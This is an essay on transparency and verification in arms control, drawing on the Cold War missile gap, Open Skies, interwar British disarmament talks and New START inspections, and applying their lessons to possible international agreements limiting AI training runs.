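# Reassurance and verification in agreements to restrain AI: what openness between rivals can correct

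## What rivals misjudge, and two uses of openness

A state considering whether to slow its work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has to judge, with poor information, what its rivals will do in the meantime. It may know roughly how many specialised chips a rival has bought and what the rival's companies publish. It knows much less about the rival's training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, often over weeks or months on thousands of chips. It may therefore overestimate the rival and race to close a lead that does not exist, or trust a promise the rival is secretly breaking and slow down alone.

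Rival states can reduce this uncertainty by opening their programmes to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, reluctantly and in part, with their nuclear weapons. This openness has two purposes. Reassurance transparency is information that a state gives a rival to keep it from overestimating the state's forces, progress or plans, in the hope that the truth is less alarming than the rival's guess. Compliance verification is collecting and judging evidence to detect a state that secretly breaks an agreed limit, so it allows for the truth being worse than the rival's guess.

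Reassurance and verification have different purposes but often use the same instruments. A declaration, a state's own statement of what it holds, may calm a nervous rival and also give an inspector a list to check. The same is true of a notification, a message that a particular event, such as a missile launch or a training run, is about to happen or has happened.

In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Antonia Chayes (2006), a law professor and former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, treats reassurance and deterrence as two functions of verification. Distrust runs through all arms control, she argues, so potential violators need a reason to fear discovery, and states that comply need a reason to believe that others do too. In her view, verification provided some of each during the Cold War, but the weapons themselves contributed far more to deterrence. Her kind of reassurance also requires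 a treaty, because a state cannot prove that it respects a limit nobody has set. It can, however, publish the size of its AI programme without any agreement in force.

### Six beliefs that can be wrong

A government's picture of its rival consists of several beliefs, and evidence that settles one of them can leave the next untouched. Six matter for a decision to hold back:

1. How large the rival's programme is: how many AI chips, data centres and researchers it can put to work.
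2. How advanced it is. A large programme can lag and a small one can lead.
3. What the rival will do next, such as start an unusually large training run or attempt a breakout, a rapid move from permitted activity to forbidden capability, faster than others can respond.
4. Whether an incident was deliberate.
5. Whether the rival keeps its promises, including where nobody is watching.
6. What it will want later, when it may be stronger or have a different government.

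Outsiders can in principle measure the current size and progress of a rival's AI program by counting chips and testing models. They can't measure its later aims this way, and the rival's own leaders may not know them. As Florini (1998) writes in *End of Secrecy*, "Transparency reveals behavior, but not intent." Americans, she notes, do not worry about British nuclear weapons because they believe Britain means them no harm, but the prospect of a nuclear Iran makes them anxious. A full and honest count of a rival's chips would do little to change that sort of anxiety.

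In *Promoting Peace with Information*, the political scientist Dan Lindley (2006) discusses incidents caused by "rogues", people who commit provocations that their government did not approve. The government may not know what they did. The other side, knowing only where the culprit came from, is inclined to punish the whole group. Even if the government promises to discipline the culprit, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has. Lindley traces the start of the Seven Years War in America partly to this problem. If a company's AI agent broke into a foreign network, the victim would likewise struggle to tell who, if anyone, had ordered it.

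States can also either overestimate or underestimate a rival. When two states are both content with the status quo and one overestimates the other, it arms needlessly and raises tension. Underestimating an aggressor is more dangerous. Lindley cites India, which was too optimistic about Chinese capabilities and intentions before China attacked in October 1962. An aggressor that overestimates its victim may decide not to attack, in which case correcting its error makes war more likely. Reassurance remedies needless alarm between states that both prefer the status quo, but it doesn't help a state that is not alarmed enough.

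### When openness calms, alarms or does nothing

Lindley sets out most of his hypotheses in opposed pairs. Transparency may calm fears by replacing worst-case estimates with facts, or it may confirm those fears. It may help rivals strike a bargain, or it may remove an ambiguity that was keeping the peace. He also expects transparency to make cheating harder, a hypothesis for which he could think of no plausible opposite. He tested these hypotheses on the Concert of Europe, the great powers' forum for managing crises after 1814, and on four United Nations peacekeeping operations.

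Information from the UN calmed fears between rivals or among voters only under particular conditions. On the Golan Heights, UN inspectors monitored limits on Israeli and Syrian forces, but the two sides already knew a good deal about each other and had no unwarranted fears for the inspectors to remove. On Cyprus, each side could repair its fortifications along the buffer zone but not strengthen them, and each tended to suspect the worst of the other's building work. This suspicion was so deep that UN reports sometimes could not dispel it. Before the election in Cambodia, some voters believed that the pencils in the polling booths held radio beacons that would reveal their choices. The rumour was widespread but not deeply held, and voters had few other sources of news, so UN broadcasts helped to dispel it. Turnout in the election reached 90%.

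Lindley infers from this that openness has a "Goldilocks zone". It calms people when they hold some false fears that are not ingrained and cannot easily learn the truth elsewhere. Outside that zone, it mostly has no effect.

Openness can also alarm a rival, sometimes usefully. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia, and the British foreign secretary revealed it to the Tsar the next day. Russia then made Prussia back down. The disclosure prevented a war because it was bad news for Russia. Lindley found little sign in his main cases that openness confirmed a rival's worst fears, though he notes that nuclear inspectors have confirmed such fears elsewhere. Inspectors who uncover a weapons programme have done their job, even though the finding reassures no one.

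It is uncertain how far this applies to two AI powers, which, unlike Cambodian voters, have satellites. By Lindley's reasoning, states with capable intelligence services should learn less from each other's announcements. Announcements about progress are likely to be the exception, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not the quality of the model trained inside it.

### Why somebody has to go and look

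Whether reassurance can suffice depends on what the rivals want. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Xinyuan Dai, 2002) builds on game theory's distinction between coordination problems and Prisoner's Dilemmas. In a coordination problem, the parties gain by matching each other, so they need to learn only each other's preferences. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each does best by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it, so they also need to learn about each other's behaviour. If two states would each prefer to slow down provided the other did, a credible statement of that preference might do much to reassure them. If each would rather race while the other waited, such a statement would provide little reassurance, because both would make it anyway. Rivals may not know which situation they are in.

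Dai then asks who notices a violation. An exporter feels a foreign trade barrier at once and complains to its government, which can take the case to the World Trade Organization. Victims of human rights abuse know what happened to them and who did it. In both fields, the injured party can reveal a violation at little cost. But when a state arms itself in violation of a treaty, other states usually feel no effect unless it tests a nuclear weapon. South Africa kept its nuclear activity hidden from the public for some twenty years. Dai uses this difference to explain why the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, unlike the members of most treaties, pay for central inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects governments' reports and visits the facilities under its safeguards, where inspectors compare the reports with records and check the location, quantity and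 composition of nuclear material.

A forbidden training run looks much more like a hidden bomb programme than like a tariff, because rivals would feel no effects during training, and perhaps none until the finished system was in use.

What an inspector can establish depends on whether the state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing relevant. To test correctness, an inspector goes to the listed places and counts. To test completeness, the inspector has to look for things that appear on no list and could be anywhere in the country. Chayes recalls that the IAEA lost credibility when it emerged that Iraq had eluded inspection before 1991. She observes that even the stricter safeguards that followed do not fully solve the problem of finding undeclared activity, whether at undeclared sites or inside declared ones. In AI, a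 state could likewise list ten data centres accurately and omit an eleventh, or list all eleven and leave out a training run inside one of them.

### What a planner learns from a declaration and from an inspection

Suppose that two states have agreed on a ceiling for training runs, and that a planner in one of them puts the chance that the other is cheating at 20%. The other state declares that all its runs have stayed under the ceiling. An honest state would send that declaration. So would a cheat, since confessing would defeat the purpose of cheating. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weights each possibility by how likely it was to produce the evidence. Here both were certain to produce it:

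(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

The figure stays at 20%, however long and detailed the document is.

Now inspectors visit, with methods that would catch 60% of cheats and, to keep the sum simple, would never accuse an honest state. They find nothing. An honest state always passes such an inspection, and a cheat passes it 40% of the time:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.08 / 0.88 ≈ 0.09

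The planner's estimate drops from 20% to about 9%. The whole of the drop comes from the chance that a cheat would have failed.

Deterrence lowers the planner's estimate before any inspection takes place. If the prospect of inspection dissuades half of the would-be cheats, the planner starts from a 10% chance of cheating instead of 20%, and a clean result lowers that to about 4%.

The result depends heavily on the 60% chance of catching a cheat, which in turn depends on whether inspections cover every relevant site. If inspectors visit only declared sites and the cheat trains its model elsewhere, they catch nobody, and a clean report leaves the planner's estimate of cheating at 20%. A second visit to the same sites would not help. If inspectors also wrongly accuse 5% of honest states, only three in four accusations are correct (0.12 / 0.16). Chayes warns that equipment with both civilian and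 military uses can mislead in either direction, citing the Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that the United States bombed in 1998.

A bare declaration is therefore useless against the suspicion of cheating, but it can correct a different belief if the sender had nothing to gain by lying. Suppose the planner thinks it equally likely that the rival owns one million advanced chips or two million, and prudently plans for two. The rival then declares one million. If a rival with two million would have said so, the planner can discard the higher figure. But if it would also have declared one million, to lull its competitor, the odds stay even.

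States that fear attack often have reason to look stronger than they are, and Lindley notes that weak states may depend more on such bluffs than strong ones. A low figure for a state's own strength is therefore easier to believe when the state would have liked to seem formidable, though such a state may prefer to publish nothing. The clearest case is when a state admits to something it had reason to hide. After the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, India declared a chemical weapons programme that it had not previously disclosed, as Florini reports, and nobody had much reason to suspect India of inventing it.

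A declaration is also more credible when others can check the figure, partly because the prospect of a check discourages false reports. Dai points to the International Labour Organization, where workers' and employers' representatives sit with governments on the conference committee, and governments know that these representatives can contradict them. A state that expects its rival to compare the number of chips it declares with satellite images and sales records has a similar reason to report accurately.

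A believable figure for size would change the estimate of how much a cheat could achieve, but not the planner's 20%. That estimate may matter as much as the 20% in the decision to slow down.

### Where the two uses meet

Verification reassures whenever an honest state passes an inspection that a cheat might have failed, as in the fall from 20% to 9%. Declarations make inspection possible on a manageable scale. An inspector who finds a hall full of chips can identify a violation if the hall is missing from the state's list, but not if there is no list. Lindley draws a related lesson from his cases, that cheating is hard even to define without rules and benchmarks.

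Chayes describes a Cold War practice that served both purposes. At agreed times, each superpower opened the roofs of its missile silos as the other's satellite passed overhead, to show that the declared missiles were still in place. This reassured the other side because the satellite could have shown an empty silo. Such access also carries a risk, since what proves compliance to an inspector may show a military planner where to aim. Under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides accepted some of that risk by exchanging lists of what they held and then sending inspectors to count on site.

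## The missile gap: a fear the Soviet Union had no wish to correct

The START exchanges came at the end of the Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union told the United States almost nothing about its nuclear forces, and American analysts had to guess. From 1957 many of them, and much of Congress, wrongly came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead from Soviet territory to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, knew he had no such lead but encouraged the belief.

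### From four launches to 500 missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and in October and November Soviet rockets put the first two satellites into orbit. The American intelligence agencies responded in December with *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, 1957), a National Intelligence Estimate, which is a secret joint judgement for the government. They wrote that the Soviet effort might be on a "crash" basis. They expected up to ten prototype missiles to be ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

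The agencies based this on four launches, two of which had carried the satellites. Their only evidence for the range and accuracy of the other two rockets was Soviet statements and the length of the test range. The figure of 500 was not based on knowledge of Soviet plans either. The agencies repeated it in August 1958, in an estimate that the State Department has published as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. They explained in a footnote that they had "selected arbitrarily" the numbers 100 and 500 to give some measure of what Soviet industry could produce.

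Politicians did not always keep that distinction in mind. According to a CIA history, Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), the Secretary of Defense testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor said there was no gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators demanded to know why the standard had changed.

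In February 1959 Khrushchev falsely announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted mass production as a fact. The claim was credible because the rockets did fly and because earlier Soviet claims had a good record. In 1957 the intelligence agencies had noted that claims of this type generally rested on real performance or an assured capability.

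A panel of missile experts that advised the CIA had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met in August 1959, it counted only 15 and concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace. The intelligence agencies stopped believing that the Soviets were running a crash programme. But in February 1960 they still forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961, when the actual number was four.

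### Why the agencies disagreed

By 1960 the agencies were openly divided. In April a working group finished examining about 95 places where the Soviets might be deploying ICBMs, and it could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, whose activity should have left traces. The Air Force replied that the searchers were missing the evidence. It could have been right, because the U-2, the high-altitude American spy plane, had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. The flights stopped after Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

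The two sides also disagreed about Soviet aims. In the August 1960 estimate, which the State Department published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Air Force's intelligence chief argued that Soviet leaders would not settle for deterrence and wanted enough superiority to impose their will on the United States. The Army's intelligence chief thought the failure to find missiles was itself significant evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

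The military services' interests probably mattered too. The Air Force ran America's ICBMs and had the most to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Parkinson and Potter observe that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August estimate served the short-term interests of the individual services.

The agencies' successive forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963 were as follows:

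| Date of estimate | Main forecast | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of main forecast |
| August 1960 | 400 (CIA director) | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | no dissent |

Later analysis put the true number at 91.

### What corrected the error

American intelligence corrected this fear without Soviet help. In August 1960 a satellite of the secret Corona programme brought back the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. A December mission photographed an ICBM site, and by the summer of 1961 better pictures showed new missile complexes under construction. Arms controllers call satellites and similar tools national technical means, because a state can use them to watch another state without that state's cooperation.

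The CIA also had a source in Moscow, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the Americans and the British. In May 1961 he reported that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM force when hardly any of it existed, but that the Soviet Union would have many missiles eventually.

A third line of evidence explained why there were so few. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, needed enormous support facilities and used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviets had decided to build only a handful and wait for a better model, the SS-7, whose existence the Americans inferred after one exploded at the test range in October 1960. Analysts had seen the SS-6 tests continue and naturally assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely, so their error came from an honest mistake as well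 as a Soviet bluff.

On 21 September 1961 the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" in their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers, to between 10 and 25. The estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), since published by the State Department, relied on good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. This coverage strengthened the Army's old argument, because failing to find missiles is stronger evidence that there are none when the search would probably have found them. The same evidence confirmed that the Soviets had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within reach of Europe. Four days later a newspaper columnist published the gist of the ICBM figures.

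The Air Force still estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. One of its reasons, according to the State Department's fuller text of *NIE 11–8/1–61*, was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". This suited Khrushchev, because his bluster was being taken as evidence of missiles he didn't have.

### Open Skies and the uses of being feared

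Before the missile gap began, Khrushchev had turned down a way of correcting such errors. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory without limit, a plan later known as Open Skies.

Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal was a large-scale attempt to reassure through transparency, with no arms limit attached. At a buffet on the evening he presented it, he told the Soviet delegation that it would dispel fear of surprise attack. Charles Bohlen's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), the American record of their talk, describes Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information that each side's intelligence service already had,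 and would leave armaments as they were.

He was right that the flights would gather intelligence, and some Americans had the same worry. The *Chicago Tribune*, quoted in *Time*'s press roundup *Ike's Proposal*, warned that the plan would give Soviet war planners what they most needed for a surprise attack. It also thought Eisenhower had made the offer so that the Soviets would refuse it.

Khrushchev's son Sergei later gave another reason in *Nikita Khrushchev's son remembers a great turning point of the Cold War* (*American Heritage*, 2000). He recalled that his father feared the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. Western leaders took the refusal to mean that Moscow was hiding something dangerous, but its secret was "that they had nothing to hide".

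A son's memory after 45 years is not strong evidence on its own, but it fits what others said. Oleg Troyanovsky, one of Khrushchev's aides, agreed in an interview published by the National Security Archive that bluffing was part of Khrushchev's strategy. He recalled Khrushchev's remark that the country was about to turn out missiles "like sausages", and laughed when the interviewer asked whether it had been true. Troyanovsky also said that Khrushchev would not protest about the U-2 flights until his forces could shoot one down, because a protest would show weakness. Penkovsky had described the bluff while it was still going on.

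A simple calculation shows how an exaggerated fear can protect the weaker side. Suppose that an American first strike would destroy each Soviet launcher with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. Against the four launchers of mid-1961, the chance of destroying them all would be

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

If an attack had a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all 150, a number within the range the agencies had forecast, would be 0.9¹⁵⁰, or about one in seven million. On average, 15 launchers would survive to fire back. A president who believed there were 150 launchers would have had every reason to rule out an attack, while one who knew there were four might at least have listened to a general who proposed it.

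The sum overstates how exposed Khrushchev was, because he also had bombers, submarine-launched missiles and the medium-range force aimed at Europe. Washington learned the truth in 1961 and did not attack. But Khrushchev could not have counted on that, and he could not have taken the figures back once he had disclosed them.

Western fear of Soviet missiles also gave Khrushchev something to bargain with. Troyanovsky said there was some bluffing in the ultimatums over Berlin, where Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to give ground. The wish for leverage is harder to deal with than fear of attack, because a believable American promise not to strike first might have made it safer for him to be honest about his weakness, but it would not have replaced the leverage he would have lost.

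The exaggeration had a drawback for the Soviet Union, because a frightened rival builds more weapons. A state that is weaker than its rival believes gains from reassuring that rival only if a smaller build-up by the rival is worth more than the protection and leverage the state gives up. Khrushchev evidently judged that it was not. An AI power whose companies lagged further behind than its rivals supposed might well keep quiet for the same reason. Its rivals could not infer much from its silence, because a state hiding a lead would keep quiet too.

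### Britain's bare cupboard

British officials between the world wars were more open about this motive, at least among themselves. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) formally model the trade-off between transparency and security, and use Cabinet papers to show how it affected the disarmament talks. France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany remained militarily inferior. Britain resisted, partly because general inspections would also reach British depots. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and in 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen so low that the risk was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it.

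The British were worried partly about how France would react. Britain had guaranteed France against German attack under the Locarno treaty, and inspectors who exposed the empty depots would have shown the French how little the guarantee was worth. The United States had the more ordinary fear that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

Britain accepted limits on battleships in the Washington and London naval treaties. Shipyards took years to build them, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work without inspections. Aircraft and soldiers were harder to monitor because factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military use. Coe and Vaynman explain the pattern by the harm inspection would do to the inspected state. They argue that states agreed to limit what outsiders could already count, but not what could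 be counted only by letting foreigners in.

The British case is better evidence than the Soviet one in one respect, because British officials wrote down their reasons at the time. It also shows that a state content with the status quo can have as strong a motive for concealment as one that wants to change it.

### What Washington built once it knew

American forces kept growing after the correction of 1961 lowered estimates of the Soviet force. If exaggerated fear had been driving the arms race, the correction should have slowed it. The CIA's short account, *What was the Missile Gap?*, leans towards this view, crediting better photography with allowing policymakers to "shift gears".

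The United States built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, its main second-generation ICBM. John D. Gresham, a popular military historian, writes that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to match the Soviet force but depended on inflated estimates from Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and missiles. Gresham also cites a figure of 10,000 missiles from the same command, ten times what the country built. Better intelligence may therefore have helped to hold the total down, though it was still roughly ten times the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1963.

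Uncertainty about the future Soviet force explains that better. Ignorance of the existing force cannot explain it, because McNamara had a fairly accurate estimate after September 1961. In that month's estimate, the agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963, but they declined to forecast beyond mid-1963. Satellites could photograph only the existing force, while a planner ordering missiles in 1961 had to consider the Soviet force of 1965 or later.

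Some historians give more weight to American ambitions. Coe and Vaynman cite Cameron (2018), who argues that beliefs about the value of nuclear superiority affected how willing the United States was to pursue arms control. They reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through an agreement, and that such beliefs therefore cannot by themselves explain why there was none. For the early 1960s, this reply seems to overlook Moscow's incentives. Washington was already ahead, and it is hard to see why Moscow would have signed an agreement that kept it behind.

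The Soviet response supports this. In March 1963, American intelligence agencies judged that Moscow was not trying to match American numbers but was far from willing to accept inferiority (*NIE 11–4–63*, 1963, State Department text). By October 1972, the Soviet Union had 1,527 operational ICBM launchers, according to a CIA estimate reproduced by The Black Vault. Penkovsky's second prediction had also come true. It is uncertain how much of this build-up was a reaction to the American one, since the agencies believed in 1961 that Soviet leaders already wanted a force of several hundred.

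Accurate information did eventually help restrain the race, in another way. Coe and Vaynman argue that a proposed freeze on missile numbers failed in 1964 because neither side could yet monitor the other well enough from outside. The SALT I talks on a similar limit succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved, but by then both countries had built the large forces that an earlier agreement might have prevented.

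## START and New START: declarations that inspectors could check

SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. But some missiles carried ten warheads under the nose cone, where satellites could not see them. To limit warheads as well, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) to allow foreign inspectors at their military bases, a measure Britain had resisted between the world wars. The United States and Russia agreed to such inspections again in New START, which they signed in 2010.

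New START allowed each side 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. A deployed missile is one in its launcher. The last limit included empty launchers because a state with many of them could load them quickly and exceed the other two limits.

For nine years the two sides checked these limits with declarations and inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 and the declarations in 2023, though both governments still said they were respecting the limits. This sequence allows a rough comparison of what each part of the system had contributed.

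### A list, and the messages that kept it current

Each side began with a declaration that listed the types, numbers and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers, gave the coordinates of its bases, and included maps of the sites where it made, stored, repaired and tested its weapons (Morić and Korda, 2025, *Inspections without Inspectors*). Every six months the two sides exchanged new figures, including the national total of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base.

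Such a list goes out of date as soon as a submarine enters a dockyard or a missile goes for repair. The two governments therefore also sent each other 43 types of notification through offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. These covered changes such as a missile leaving its launcher or a heavy bomber spending more than 24 hours abroad. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the governments exchanged 1,800 in the first year. By 1 February 2023 the official total was 25,449, an average of nearly six a day.

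Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, which the other side could look up in the database. An inspector who found an identifier that was not in the database, or the same identifier at two bases, would have had evidence of a false declaration.

It is harder to check that such a list is complete, and for this New START relied partly on tracking missiles as they left the factory. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its plant at Votkinsk, and to report its arrival, so that American satellites could look for the shipment. To build a hidden force, Russia would have had to move missiles out of Votkinsk undetected or make them elsewhere. A register of AI chips could likewise start at the factories that make them.

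Two further measures helped each side better understand the other's weapons. Each year the two sides exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight, from up to five launches on each side. New START did not restrict new types of missile, so the telemetry was not needed to enforce a limit and served mainly as reassurance. Each side also exhibited weapons to the other's specialists, because inspectors could hardly check an entry in the database without knowing what the weapon looked like. The Americans displayed the B-2A stealth bomber, and showed the B-1B once to demonstrate that it could no longer carry nuclear arms. The Russians gave American observers their first access to the RS-24, a mobile missile with several warheads.

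### Counting the bumps

Each side could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases for deployed missiles, submarines and bombers. Up to eight were "Type Two" inspections, at sites that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots and test ranges, or where the other side said it had eliminated or converted launchers.

A Type One visit to a missile base tested the declared number of warheads. The main steps appear in Morić and Korda's account and in the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025):

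1. The inspectors announced which base they wanted to see, and the hosts had an hour before they had to lock it down.
2. The hosts declared how many reentry vehicles sat on each deployed missile at the base. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere.
3. The inspectors chose one missile.
4. The hosts opened it in its launcher, or took off the front section and drove it to another building while the inspectors kept it in sight.
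5. The inspectors counted the reentry vehicles, which the hosts could cover to hide their design, and compared the result with the declared number.

The covers were a compromise between transparency and security, since an inspector only had to count the bumps under the cloth. But Russian inspectors complained about the hard covers the Americans used on their Trident II submarine missile, because they worried that the missile could carry more than eight warheads.

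Lying was risky because the hosts had to declare how many warheads each missile carried before they knew which missile the inspectors would open. The numbers for the missiles at a base also had to add up to the base's total, after allowing for recent changes, and the base totals had to add up to the national total. A country that hid extra warheads on its declared missiles therefore had to lie about particular missiles.

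New START's declarations and inspections were of little use without each other. The treaty did not limit how many reentry vehicles a single missile could carry, so an inspector who counted six had found a violation only if the host country had declared a different number. Without inspections, the declared figures would not have eased suspicions of cheating.

### How much ten visits could find

Suppose that one missile in twenty carried more warheads than its base had declared, and that inspectors opened ten missiles a year at random. Each check would have a 95% chance of landing on an honest missile. The chance that at least one of the ten would expose a false declaration is

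1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A cheat would therefore have a 60% chance of escaping detection for one year, but only about an 8% chance of escaping it for five. A planner who initially thought there was a 20% chance of exactly this scheme would lower that estimate to 13% after one year of clean inspections and to 2% after five.

The chance of discovery rises steeply with the scale of the cheating. The following table assumes a country with 400 deployed missiles that puts two undeclared warheads on each missile it cheats with:

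| Missiles with extra warheads | Extra warheads in all | Chance that ten checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10% |
| 20 | 40 | 40% |
| 80 | 160 | 89% |
| 200 | 400 | 99.9% |

Ten inspections a year would often miss a few dozen extra warheads, but a country already allowed 1,550 would gain little from them. The inspections would almost certainly reveal 400 extra warheads, which is about how many Russia could add to its land-based missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The State Department also said the inspections helped deter false declarations.

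These figures somewhat overstate how well the inspections worked. Some Type One visits went to air bases, where there were no missiles to open. The calculation also assumes that the hosts could not tamper with the sample, but American inspectors saw that Russia often had enough time to drive mobile launchers off the base in the hour before the lockdown. Inspectors also could not enter warhead storage buildings. The treaty set no limit on warheads in storage or on short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 by outside estimates.

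### What changed between 1991 and 2010

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes the later system as cheaper and less complex than the one it replaced. The main differences were these:

| | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| Limit on launchers and bombers | 1,600 | 800 |
| How missile warheads counted | a fixed number for each missile | the actual number on each missile |
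| Telemetry | open sharing, with few exceptions | up to five launches a year on each side |
| Votkinsk missile plant | continuous monitoring | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the Bush administration had agreed to give up the monitoring at Votkinsk, and Russia rejected American efforts to restore it.

The change in counting mattered most for what came later, because it made the warhead limit depend much more on inspectors. START assigned each missile a fixed number of warheads, whether or not it carried that many. An upper limit could therefore be calculated from the number of launchers, and satellites could do much of the counting. New START counted the warheads actually on the missiles, which was more accurate and gave a country credit for leaving some places empty. But checking that figure required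 someone to look under the nose cone.

### What the Americans could still tell without inspectors

The two governments had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when they suspended them because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The treaty allowed each side 18 a year, or 324 between them over nine full treaty years, so both had evidently used nearly all their visits. The American compliance report of 2020 found both countries in full compliance with New START, as the Federation of American Scientists noted that year.

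The inspections never resumed. In August 2022 the United States announced a visit, and the next day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection. It complained that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases. On 28 February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Putin demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks before Russia would return. The United States then withheld its own data and, from June, its notifications.

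The information Washington received therefore shrank in steps, and so did its confidence about the warhead limit:

| Period | What Russia supplied under the treaty | American finding on the warhead limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2020 | data, notifications, inspections | Russia in compliance |
| 2022 | data and notifications | compliance unconfirmed, but Russia probably under the limit at the end of the year |
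| 2023 | notifications until 28 February | compliance unconfirmed, but no large-scale excess |
| 2024 | nothing | compliance unconfirmed; no large-scale excess, but possibly a small one at times |

The finding for 2024 was the most worrying. The State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but thought Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of it. The department called this a serious compliance concern, though not a threat to American security. Russia repeated in December 2024 that it would keep to the limits, but declined to provide information that might have eased the concern.

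Such an excess could have occurred without any plan to cheat. Warhead totals rise and fall as submarines enter and leave long-term maintenance, so a country near the ceiling can exceed it unintentionally. The Americans had learned of such changes through notifications under the treaty, and once those stopped they had to infer them.

Satellites and other national technical means can follow silos, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to build in secret, but they are much worse at telling whether a missile carries three warheads or four. The State Department wrote that declarations and inspections had supplied information that national technical means could not. It added that resuming the declarations and inspections would not have removed all uncertainty about Russia's exact total in 2024.

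Morić and Korda are more hopeful. They take the American confidence about 2024 as proof that remote monitoring could have detected significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection. That goes somewhat too far. As far as anyone has disclosed, there was no large violation to detect, so the episode shows that American analysts were confident but does not test how often they would have been right. The analysts also had years of inspected declarations, which listed where the Russian missiles were and how many warheads each base held, so they knew more than an agency that began with satellites alone would have known. Estimates built on such a baseline get worse as the baseline ages.

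The two countries were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches in late 2025, under a separate agreement from 1988. These notifications keep one side from mistaking a test for an attack. They probably outlasted the inspections because they reveal little that an enemy could use and benefit both sides even when neither trusts the other.

### After 5 February 2026

In September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for a year after it expired, but he did not offer to restore verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time since 1972.

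Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, describes the diplomacy of the next few weeks. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and better one. American officials wanted it to cover Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, and one of them noted that the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve. China declined to take part. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month extension, which Russia confirmed but the United States did not. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

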